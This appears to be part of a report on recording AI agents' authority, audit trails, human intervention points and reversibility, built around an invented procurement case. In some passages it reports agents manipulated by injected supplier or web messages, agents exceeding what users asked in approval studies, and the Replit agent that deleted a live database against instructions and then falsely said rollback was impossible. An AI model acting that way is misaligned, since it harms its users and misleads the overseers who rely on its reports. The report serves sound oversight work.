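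Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank gave a similar list at a webinar in November 2026, reported in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. The list also includes whether the holder may act alone or only jointly with someone else. Eichholtzer rated existing public infrastructure as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. Eichholtzer said the means to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority are still "to be built".

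The record needs two times for a revocation. If the finance director revokes M-118 at 10:00 and the agent orders at 10:20, a reviewer has to know both when the director revoked it and when the ordering system received the revocation.

### Narrowing by intersection

The head of purchasing, the mandate and the credential each set a different limit on the negotiating agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* gives a rule for combining limits along a delegation chain, under which an agent may do only what every link permits, counting only permissions that have not expired.

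*A*(*t*) = *C*₁(*t*) ∩ *C*₂(*t*) ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ(*t*)

Here *C*ᵢ(*t*) is the set of acts that link *i* permits at time *t*, and *A*(*t*) is the set of acts left to the agent. The credential is a technical limit, not a link in the chain, but it can be included in the same calculation.

| | Acts | Limit in euros | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of purchasing | Order any supplies | 250,000 | All of 2026 |
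| Mandate M-118 | Order valves for V-17 | 200,000 | 11 to 31 March |
| Agent's credential | Place any order | 500,000 | Until withdrawn |
| **Intersection** | **Order valves for V-17** | **200,000** | **11 to 31 March** |

For amounts, the intersection is simply the smallest figure. The effective limit is 200,000 euros, so M-118 covers the order for 186,000.

The credential's excess permissions are still dangerous. Suppose a supplier's message persuades the agent to order three years' stock for 400,000 euros. Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own powers for someone who has no right to them. An ordering system that checks only the credential will accept the order, but one that calculates the intersection would refuse it, however persuasive the message was. One kind of credential, the macaroon, has this narrowing built in, because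 whoever holds it can add restrictions before passing it on but cannot remove any.

When a limit applies to total spending, the ordering system has to check each order against the amount that remains. If the agent had already spent 30,000 euros on valves under M-118, only 170,000 would remain and the order would not be covered. The system therefore has to keep a running total and store it with each order.

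An agent's authority can also change when its issuer's limit changes. If the board cuts the head of purchasing's limit to 150,000 euros on the morning of the order, the formula gives an effective limit of 150,000, although nobody changed M-118. A firm might prefer to let a mandate keep the authority it had when the head signed it. Either rule can work, but the firm has to choose one beforehand and record the issuer's limit both when the mandate is signed and when the order is placed.

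Tasks and authority may also reach an agent by different routes. The screening agent got its task from the orchestrating agent, but its authority, M-112, came directly from the head of purchasing. If the authority had also come through the orchestrating agent, and that agent's own mandate had covered only handing out tasks, the intersection of the mandates would have included no right to drop anybody. A token that lists only who passed on the task does not show which route the authority took.

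### A purchase under Google's payment protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a way for agents to prove that someone authorised a purchase. Its documentation uses shoes and concert tickets as examples, but the protocol accepts any payment method, so the valves can serve as an example too. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides authorisation between a Checkout Mandate, for what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate, for how it pays. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a purchase still to be found, or closed, covering one particular purchase.

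If the head of purchasing leaves the agent to order alone, the steps are as follows (ignoring VAT).

1. The negotiating agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists acceptable suppliers, items and quantities. The Payment Mandate lists acceptable payees, sets the limit of 200,000 euros and includes a hash of the open Checkout Mandate.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows both drafts to the head of purchasing. Once the head approves, it signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
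3. The agent agrees on an order with one supplier, which returns a signed checkout with the items and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates. The Checkout Mandate contains the supplier's signed checkout and its hash. The Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount of 186,000 euros, the payment method and the same hash.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the manufacturer's payment details. The provider checks the closed mandate against the conditions in the open one and issues a payment token.
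6. The agent sends that token and both Checkout Mandates to the supplier. The supplier checks the hash and the conditions, then asks its payment processor to take the money.
7. The supplier signs a Checkout Receipt and the processor signs a Payment Receipt. Each reports success or an error and contains the hash of the closed mandate it belongs to.

If the head of purchasing is present, the trusted surface shows the final checkout and the head approves the closed mandates directly. A supplier that doubts whether an order meets the conditions can return an error that gets the head involved again. AP2 also forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Without that rule, the agent could place two orders for 186,000 euros, each within the limit.

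In a dispute, a reviewer recalculates the hash of the checkout and confirms that both closed mandates contain it. The reviewer then checks that each receipt matches its mandate and that the purchase met the conditions. If these checks pass, the documents are evidence of what the head of purchasing approved and what each company saw. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the documents or how a reviewer obtains them. It also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so the delegation from the orchestrating agent to the negotiating agent would need a separate record.

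The decision record should contain the spending limit as the credential provider understood it, with its unit, because AP2's rules on units are inconsistent and incomplete. Its *Payment Mandate* defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so 200,000 euros is written as "20000000", yet one of its examples gives a limit as "100.50". For a budget across several payments, it states no unit. Software that read the manufacturer's limit as euros would allow 20 million euros.

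### The binding gap and a rival scheme

Issue 211 in AP2's public code repository describes a gap in how the protocol binds a payment to a purchase, which version 0.2 partly closes. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the checkout that the supplier signed, so attaching the payment to a different order would break the match. But the verification rules do not expressly require anyone to compare the amount in the Payment Mandate with the total in the checkout. If the checkout came to 186,000 euros and the agent signed a payment of 196,000, the hashes would still match and the payment would stay under the limit. The processor must check that the payment credential is "appropriately scoped" to the checkout, which a careful processor could read as including the amount. The manufacturer should compare the two amounts itself and record the result.

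A smaller problem is that someone who holds only the hash could guess a likely order, hash the guess and see whether it matches, unless the signature on the checkout adds enough randomness. Version 0.2 contains two rules on this, according to the documentation of UCP, a shopping protocol designed to work with AP2. One permits only signature methods with a random element, and the other permits any method if the signed content is unpredictable enough. So a supplier's software could follow one rule and a verifier's the other.

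Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, which will develop it alongside Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Dock, which sells digital credential software, recommends in its blog post *Truvera enables AP2 mandate issuance* treating version 0.2 as a baseline for testing, not a finished standard.

The company Proof has launched x401, a broader rival to AP2. According to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, x401 lets any online service request proof of who authorised an agent's actions. AP2 gives such proof only to the companies involved in a sale. Under x401, the manufacturer's supplier registry could in principle require proof from the screening agent before saving a shortlist without K. AP2 is more useful once there is a purchase, because its conditions on items, payees and amounts are already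 in a form that software can check.

Both schemes need a place to keep proof of authority. Eichholtzer describes three options for a service that has to check an agent's authority: it can hold the authorisation record itself, query an official source, or accept a signed document from the agent. AP2 uses signed documents, which a service can check without contacting the issuer. But a service that checks only the document won't know if the finance director has since revoked the mandate, so AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. A live query would show the revocation, but it leaves evidence only if someone stores the answer.

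### Did anyone authorise dropping K?

AP2 defines two conditions for checkouts and eight for payments, covering merchants, items, payees, payment methods, payment services, amounts, budgets, repetition, dates and the link between the two mandates. All ten concern the purchase that goes ahead. If the manufacturer had only AP2 mandates on file, K could argue that someone had authorised the spending but nobody had authorised K's exclusion.

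The list of allowed merchants is the condition that comes closest to a decision about K. By approving three suppliers, the head of purchasing barred the agent from ordering from the other 237, including K. But the negotiating agent drafted the list eight days after the screening, and the head saw only the three names and none of the 45 removed, so it would be a stretch to say that the head made a decision about K. The winner's copy of the mandate would not help K either. To protect the buyer's privacy, the agent reveals only the entry for the supplier it is dealing with and keeps the others as hashes, and the trusted surface may add dummy hashes so that nobody can count the real ones. A manufacturer that wants to prove later who was on the list has to keep the full version.

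AP2 does not try to check the agent's choice. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* considers an attack in which hidden instructions on a web page make the agent choose badly. The conditions limit the possible loss, but the agent can still make a bad choice that meets them.

There are two good replies to K. First, an agent with a mandate to buy valves has to choose a supplier, and choosing one of 240 means leaving out 239, so permission to buy implies some permission to pass suppliers over. Second, a private buyer ordinarily needs nobody's permission not to buy from K, unless a contract or a law gives K a right to take part. The second reply may well settle what the manufacturer owes K, but not whether the agent stayed within what the head of purchasing had allowed. That internal question depends on facts that no payment mandate contains.

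| What the records show | Did anyone authorise dropping K? |
|---|---|
| M-112 in force, certificate expired under SC-7, version 4 | Yes, the head of purchasing |
| M-112 in force, K dropped on a ground outside SC-1 to SC-9 | No |
| Orchestrating agent misread a note and had K removed, with no mandate of its own to drop suppliers | No |
| Only a mandate to buy valves, and no policy on selection | Perhaps, by implication |
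| M-112 cited, but no surviving copy of its text | Undecidable |

So K's argument is right about payment mandates, but its conclusion goes too far, because a firm can authorise exclusions separately, as M-112 does. The argument applies better to the 11 suppliers that matched the search but fell past the limit of 60 results. Suppose a developer set that limit years ago to keep pages short. The developer had authority to configure the search tool, and the head of purchasing had authority to exclude suppliers, but neither decided to exclude those 11.

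A firm could extend AP2, which lets anyone define a new condition by giving it a name, a format and a method of checking. A new condition could require every closed Checkout Mandate to contain a hash of the list of exclusions. But the supplier checks that mandate, and a supplier that has just won an order has no reason to ask how its competitors lost, so the manufacturer's own ordering system would have to make the check.

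The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol, launched with Google and IBM among its backers, leaves the same gap. It is meant to establish the terms, governing law and means of redress for deals between agents, while other protocols cover who acted and what they paid. K never had a deal, so none of the resulting records would be about K.

### A confirmation is not a grant

Even when an authorisation exists, its only trace may be a click. Suppose the negotiating agent asks in its chat window, "Order from supplier D for 186,000 euros?", and its log then shows "confirmed by head of purchasing". The agent's own software wrote that line, whereas a grant is a permission that a system outside the agent's control issues and records.

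*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented law-office agent that summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Its policy, P-7, requires a grant for each external email with an attachment. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. Two of the emails compare as follows.

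| | Email tx-19, 4 March | Email tx-23, 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Names grant g-5531 | Confirmation by user "alvarez" in the chat window, no grant |
| Authorisation server | User approved that recipient and attachment at 10:02:11 | No grant that covers the email |
| Mail gateway | Delivered at 10:02:15, attachment matches | Delivered to a press address, attachment matches |
| Finding | Complied with P-7 | Violated P-7 |

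If the server's log is complete for the period, tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about every email. This finding shows only that the approval P-7 requires does not exist. The user may still have wanted to send the document.

Zhao also proves that the agent's own log cannot support the claim. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient or the amount. If no independent record contains such an approval for an action, the records could be identical whether or not a person approved it. A reviewer who answered "supported" would be wrong if nobody had. For the valves, the head may have clicked "yes" to 186,000 euros, or the software may have written the line after a click about the delivery date.

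The proof assumes that the independent systems are accurate and that anything done under a signed-in account was done by its owner. If a colleague used the head's unlocked computer, the grant would show no sign of it. A grant also doesn't show that the approver understood what they were approving, which depends on how the firm arranges human review. Zhao cites South and colleagues, who argue for authenticated delegation, meaning that outsiders should be able to verify who authorised an agent, and a grant does make that possible.

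Requiring grants need not create too many requests for anyone to handle, because under P-7 one grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. Similarly, the head of purchasing could give a single advance approval for removing every supplier that fails SC-7.

### Minimum audit fields in the IETF draft

Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division, also distinguish confirmations from grants in their July 2026 draft. Under that draft, a confirmation within the agent's own interface is not an authorisation by itself, and the agent must tie it to a grant from an authorisation server. The Internet Engineering Task Force's working group on the identity of software workloads later adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version in September 2026. Adoption gives the text more weight than an individual's proposal, but it is still a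 draft.

The draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven entries. For the valve order they might read as follows.

```
agent              negotiating agent 1.6
on behalf of       head of purchasing
resource           ordering system
action, decision   create order: permitted
time, reference    12 March 2026, 10:20:07; V-17-0312
risk state         normal
revocations        none
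```

These entries include the requested action but not its arguments (the values that determine what it does), a gap Zhao points out in the working group's version. The example contains no supplier, items or price. An order for 186,000 euros and one for 400,000 would produce the same seven entries, so a reader could not tell from them whether the agent kept to its limit.

Kasselman and colleagues provide a way to tie permission to an amount. A service can exchange a general access token for a short-lived transaction token that is valid for one transaction, and software cannot reuse it with a changed amount. But for security, their draft recommends logging only a token's identifier or hash. The ordering system could therefore enforce the right limit at 10:20 but leave no log showing the amount to anyone who checked in September. Firms may log more than this, and the manufacturer should also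 record the supplier, the items, the amount and the mandate's version.

### Authority in agency law

Authority may exist in law even when the grant is missing from the record. Agency law, the rules on acting for others, mostly lets a principal authorise a representative in any form, including a nod. (The legal term is "agent", but this report uses "representative" to avoid confusion with software.) If the head of purchasing did click "yes", the order may have been authorised but badly documented.

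The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a widely used summary of American law, describes three ways a representative's act can bind a principal. Suppose the negotiating agent had placed an order for 215,000 euros, above its limit.

Actual authority exists if the representative reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. It also covers acts that the task implies, such as asking for a delivery date. A human buyer with a written limit of 200,000 euros could not reasonably believe that 215,000 was allowed.

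Under apparent authority, the manufacturer is bound if something it did, such as paying earlier orders of that size without complaint, led the supplier to reasonably believe that the buyer had authority. It therefore matters what the supplier could see. AP2 puts the limit on the amount in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, while the supplier receives the Checkout Mandate. Normally the credential provider would refuse a payment over the limit before the supplier accepted the order. But manufacturers often order first and pay an invoice later, and a supplier that never saw the limit could then have a good claim.

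Ratification is approval after the event. If the head of purchasing learns of the 215,000-euro order and accepts the valves, the order binds the manufacturer as if it had been authorised from the start. The head can ratify only orders within their own limit of 250,000 euros. Under section 177 of the German Civil Code, if the supplier asks the manufacturer whether it approves and gets no answer within two weeks, the approval counts as refused. The decision record should give a ratification its own entry and date. Raising the limit in M-118 to 215,000 euros instead would make the record wrongly show that the agent had authority when it acted.

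Paying for the valves would not ratify K's exclusion. Ratification generally requires knowledge of the important facts, and the head may never have heard of K. These doctrines also concern acts that affect a principal's legal relations with others, and leaving K off a list usually does not affect those relations.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this applies to software. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a representative. On that view, the manufacturer itself sent the order for 215,000 euros, and an internal limit that the supplier never saw is no defence. The opposing view is that a program which selects suppliers and negotiates prices does the work of a representative, so the law should give effect to limits on its authority as it does for a human representative. Apparent authority would carry over easily, because the *Restatement*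 defines it for "an agent or other actor" and the test depends on what the supplier believed. Actual authority would be harder to apply, because it depends on a reasonable belief that software may not have, and a court would probably have to look at the text of the mandate instead. A program also has no money to compensate the other side, as a human who exceeds their authority may have to do.

Speakers on a liability panel at FIDO's Authenticate 2026 conference noted that the law of delegation developed around estate agents and other human representatives. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, and that long-term trust will need regulation. Card rules would do little to protect a manufacturer that pays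 by invoice.

The two views differ least when the supplier has seen the limit. A supplier that has read "200,000 euros" can hardly claim it thought an order for 215,000 was authorised, whether the law treats the sender as a representative or as a machine. The manufacturer can send M-118 to each supplier before negotiations start and keep proof of receipt, but it may not want to, because every supplier would then know how much the manufacturer was prepared to pay.

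## Where a person could step in, and what could be undone

The finance director can revoke mandate M-118, but a revocation at 10:21 on 12 March would have come a minute after the negotiating agent placed its order. A person can prevent an action only until it takes effect. After that, they can try to undo it, but this often costs more as time passes and eventually becomes impossible. A decision record should therefore show together who could still have changed the outcome and until when.

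An intervention point is a moment when somebody could have changed a particular outcome. That person needs the authority to change it, relevant information, enough time to use that information, and a real alternative to letting the agents continue.

At 10:10 on 12 March, the purchasing manager received the three remaining quotes and a message saying that the negotiating agent would order from supplier D at 10:20. Whether the manager could have intervened in those ten minutes depends on the outcome in question.

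| Condition | Choosing another of the three | Putting K back |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | No, only the head of purchasing can reopen quotes |
| Information | Price, delivery date and score of each | None, the screen showed only the three quotes |
| Time | Ten minutes | Ten minutes, for a quote that takes days |
| Alternative | Two other quotes, or holding the order | None |

The manager could have switched to another supplier, though ten minutes is not long for an order of 186,000 euros. The manager could do nothing for the 237 suppliers that had already dropped out.

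A person could have stepped in on K's case on 3 March, when the manager had the list of 45 exclusions and the rule for each from 09:14 until noon. That is about 165 minutes, or 3 minutes 40 seconds per supplier, but only 40 seconds each if the manager was in meetings until 11:30. Nobody had a chance to step in for the valve maker with the old category code, because nobody received a list of the 180 suppliers that the search left out.

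Firms often count other arrangements as human oversight. An approval click shows that somebody approved an action, but that person may not have had the information to judge it. An alert informs someone without giving them authority to act, and it may arrive too late. An off switch lets someone stop an agent, but stopping the negotiating agent at 10:25 would not have cancelled the order, and stopping the screening agent would not have put K back on the list.

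*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lists seven stages of a run at which software can create an intervention point: when an agent forms a plan, retrieves information, selects a tool, fills in the tool's arguments, commits the action and receives the response, and when the system seals the audit record. The commit is the last moment at which blocking an action is enough. After it, somebody has to compensate for the effects. The order's commit came at 10:20:07. Intervening earlier can change more. Correcting the search query would have affected up to 240 suppliers, while holding the order affected three.

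### What to record

For the ten minutes on 12 March, the record might read as follows.

```
outcome         choice of supplier for V-17
open            12 March 2026, 10:10:00 to 10:20:00
who could act   purchasing manager; no deputy named
could do        pick another of the three quotes; hold the order
could not do    reopen quotes (head of purchasing only)
shown           three quotes: price, delivery date, score
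                (copy of the screen attached)
not shown       237 excluded suppliers and the reasons
if no answer    order goes to supplier D
what happened   manager opened the message at 10:16:40;
                no reply; order sent at 10:20:07
```

The manager nominally had ten minutes but used at most 3 minutes 20 seconds. If the record omitted when the manager opened the message, a reviewer would credit the firm with a longer review than took place.

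The manufacturer had decided that silence meant consent. A record containing only "no objection" would look the same whether the manager had studied the quotes and agreed or had been travelling and never seen them. The record should therefore include the rule about silence and evidence that the message reached the manager. The five-plane design offers a safer default. Its "defer" command holds an action until a stated condition is true. If the deadline passes first, the system decides again, often pausing or referring the matter to a person. This causes delay, which a firm may reasonably accept for an order of this size but not for each of 45 exclusions.

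A copy of the screen matters because without it, a later reader will assume that the manager knew everything recorded in the system. The manufacturer's database held K's name, its certificate date and the rule, but the manager's screen showed none of these on 12 March.

### How people approve agents' actions

Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of the permission requests they see. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make suggests that if people approve 99% of proposals, the approval is probably a rubber stamp. A high approval rate is a sensible warning sign, but nobody can tell a careful reviewer from a careless one without knowing which proposals were bad. If 7% of an agent's proposals were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 93%.

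In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers twelve agent requests each to review, half of them forbidden by the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to receive only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing where the file came from. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, each shown a different amount of information.

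| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

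Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero. Even the best-informed group approved about one forbidden request in four. The manager who saw three quotes and a recommendation had information closest to that in the first row, so a firm can't assume that a click to approve, or in this case the manager's silence, reflected a judgement about how the agents had arrived at those three quotes.

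Asking a person to approve every action does not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group, helped by a model that let some actions through and referred the rest to them, blocked 53.9%. A third group, who set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, blocked only about 40%.

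The standing rules failed because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the agent was running, and then usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a manager's assurance that they were in control is weak evidence of actual control.

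Fatigue explains part of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that learns from a manager's past approvals could therefore mistake approvals given in a hurry for signs of trust.

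Some firms let a second model, instead of a person, approve actions. Anthropic's automatic mode let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approving model identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said earlier as consent. The record should not present a model's approval as a person's.

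### From approving to watching

The largest body of evidence on everyday use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers sessions in Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' own agents, from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

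Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people are in a position to intervene. The experiments above support the first of these claims. British regulators ask for clear thresholds for when an agent must seek approval in DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which is compatible with Anthropic's argument.

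Watching an agent works well when it writes code, because a programmer can usually test a change and reverse it. Watching is less useful for a purchase. If the manager had started reading the negotiating agent's messages at 10:21, they could have followed every step, but they would have had to cancel an order to change any of them.

The sample of tool calls is less informative about human involvement. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, but Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because its model Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes identified a human where there was none. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where a person could presumably contribute most.

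### Following wrong advice

Even a manager who looks closely tends to rely too much on the machine's recommendation and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

The measured effect of wrong AI advice on people's judgements varies widely between studies. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong, and these cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts who estimated a value from tissue samples gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *What is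 Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the general public switched from their own answer to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at West Point, the American military academy, did so in 3.9%.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the mammography rates cover only cases with wrong advice, while the 560 assessments include many in which the advice was right. In the two studies with low rates, participants had also given their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them harder to sway. If so, a simple remedy is for the manufacturer to show the manager the quotes without scores and ask for a choice before revealing which supplier the agents prefer. The record can then include both choices.

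In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but they made larger errors when they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. In the valve purchase, accepting supplier D took no effort, while choosing another supplier meant reading the quotes and writing a reply. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the manager was allowed to disagree and how much effort it would have taken.

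Laboratory rates won't transfer directly to purchasing, where there may be no single right answer. But they give little reason to expect that a competent person at the end of the process will catch the agents' mistakes.

### Restoring, compensating and claiming

Whether someone can undo an action depends on when they try, how much they are prepared to pay, and whose position they want to restore.

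The strongest form of undoing is restoration, which returns things to exactly how they were. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for it. Somebody must have saved the earlier state in full, the person or firm concerned must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The shortlist saved at 09:14:21 on 3 March met all three until noon, when the requests for quotes went out to 15 suppliers. After that, the manufacturer could still change the list but could not take back what those suppliers knew.

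Restoring a saved copy can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second person edit another paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. In all four versions of the test, the restore removed both the agent's mistake and the second person's work. If the manufacturer had restored the 3 March purchase file on 9 March to put K back, it could have erased every quote received in between. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work, but when both edits were on the same line, the software had to leave the decision to a person.

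Where restoration isn't possible, a firm can compensate by taking a further action to offset the first. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes this approach for long database transactions that would otherwise block other users. It defines a saga as a long transaction split into a sequence of smaller ones. Either all of them succeed, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part it has already carried out. For the valves, a withdrawal notice compensates for a request for quotes, a cancellation for an order, and a refund for a payment.

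Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that compensation does not necessarily return a system to its starting state, and that nobody can write it once for all applications because it depends on what each step did. In its description of sagas, Microsoft calls the step that is the point of no return a pivot transaction. Every purchase has such a step, and the record should identify it.

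*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always roll back by deleting the latest text, from the state of the world, which it can only partly roll back. An engineer can quickly delete the orchestrating agent's misreading of the note about K, but that won't put K back on the list.

A legal remedy is a claim that one party can enforce against another, such as a right to reject faulty goods or receive damages. It may cover the claimant's financial loss in full, but someone else decides whether and when. It also has deadlines. Under section 377 of the German Commercial Code, a business must inspect the goods it buys and report defects promptly, or it normally loses its claims over them. If the agents handled the delivery and nobody opened the crates, the manufacturer could lose a remedy without anyone having made a decision.

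### When the order became hard to undo

Suppose supplier D's terms let a customer cancel free of charge for 24 hours. After that, cancelling costs 15% of the price, or 0.15 × 186,000 = 27,900 euros. Once D has dispatched the valves, which it plans to do on 13 April, the customer can only ask to return them.

| Period | What the manufacturer can do | Cost | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
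| Until 12 March, 10:20 | Hold the order | None | Nobody's |
| Until 13 March, 10:20 | Cancel | None | Nobody's |
| Until dispatch on 13 April | Cancel | 27,900 euros | Nobody's |
| After dispatch | Return the valves | Freight, and whatever D deducts | Supplier D's |

An entry reading "reversible: yes" would be true on 12 March but misleading by the middle of April. It would also not show whether undoing the order was worth it. If the manager had discovered on 16 March that K's certificate had been valid all along, replacing the order would have saved money only if K charged less than 186,000 − 27,900 = 158,100 euros. At 165,000 euros, K would have been the cheaper supplier, but switching would have left the manufacturer 6,900 euros worse off.

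Until 10 March, the manager could have invited K to quote at no cost. Until 10:20 on 13 March, the head of purchasing could have cancelled the order free of charge and reopened the quotes. After that, cancelling would have cost 27,900 euros, and was possible only until 13 April. By September, the manufacturer had its valves and no reason to buy more. It could correct K's entry in the registry, apologise, or invite K to the next purchase, but none of these would give K back the lost sale. K could claim damages only if it had a legal right to be considered for the order, which it may not have.

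K learned of its exclusion only after all these dates had passed. An automatic notice on 3 March, stating the rule and the certificate date, would have given K a week to send a newer certificate. The manufacturer's power to reverse the exclusion was of little use while K, the only party with a reason to request a reversal, did not know it had been excluded.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns such differences into a number by scoring each proposed action from 0 to 1 before an agent takes it. An action with an exact inverse scores highest, one with a time limit counts only until the limit passes, and one that needs compensation loses points for the loss involved, such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible action scores zero, and a sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If someone set the loss for the 15% charge at 0.15 and was otherwise certain of the terms, cancelling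 under that charge would score 1 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.85, just above the 0.80 threshold below which POLAR blocks an action.

Blocking actions can reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In tests with simulated customers, POLAR increased task completion for four out of six models on airline tasks but reduced it for five out of six on retail tasks. These scores don't measure prevented harm, so they don't show whether the blocked actions were worth blocking. The results still suggest that a firm can't simply forbid every action it can't reverse, since a purchasing agent's job is to place orders.

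### How many actions are irreversible

Two counts from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible. Its example was an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 agent tools from 20 software servers and rated 115 of them (21.5%) as irreversible. Among the tools that change something, the share was 56.7%.

The first figure counts what agents did, while the second counts what they could do. An agent may read a hundred files for every message it sends, and nearly half of Anthropic's calls came from software engineering, where most changes are easy to reverse. Both counts also depend on disputable judgements. Claude classified the calls one at a time, without seeing what followed. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their ratings with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI suggestions, only 75 of the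 reviewed ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower.

A low share is not very informative about a single purchase. If the agents made 2,000 tool calls to buy the valves, the 15 requests for quotes and the order would make up only 0.8% of them, but they would be the only calls that any supplier noticed.

Neither count would include K's exclusion. The call that removed K saved a shortlist, which is easy to restore. The exclusion became final when a deadline passed on 10 March, without any agent acting. A system that requires approval only for irreversible actions would therefore not have required it for K's removal. To catch such cases, the manufacturer has to schedule a reminder before a reversible step becomes irreversible, early enough for someone to act.

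Sorting actions by reversibility may not do much to reduce how often people are asked for approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs from two public benchmarks. Their approval system, which sorts actions this way and also checks for possible data leaks, would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing.

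### Where to get the answer

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. When Lemkin asked about restoring it, the agent replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The accounts differ on the method, but in both the data was recovered.

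The agent had no special knowledge of what Replit's servers had kept. It produced a plausible sentence about backups, just as the screening agent produced "limited delivery record" as a reason for dropping K. A false statement about backups can do more damage than a false reason, because it may discourage someone from trying to recover the data while there is still time. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan can now return a production database to any point in the previous seven days. A customer on that plan who believed such an agent for eight days could no longer recover the data this way.

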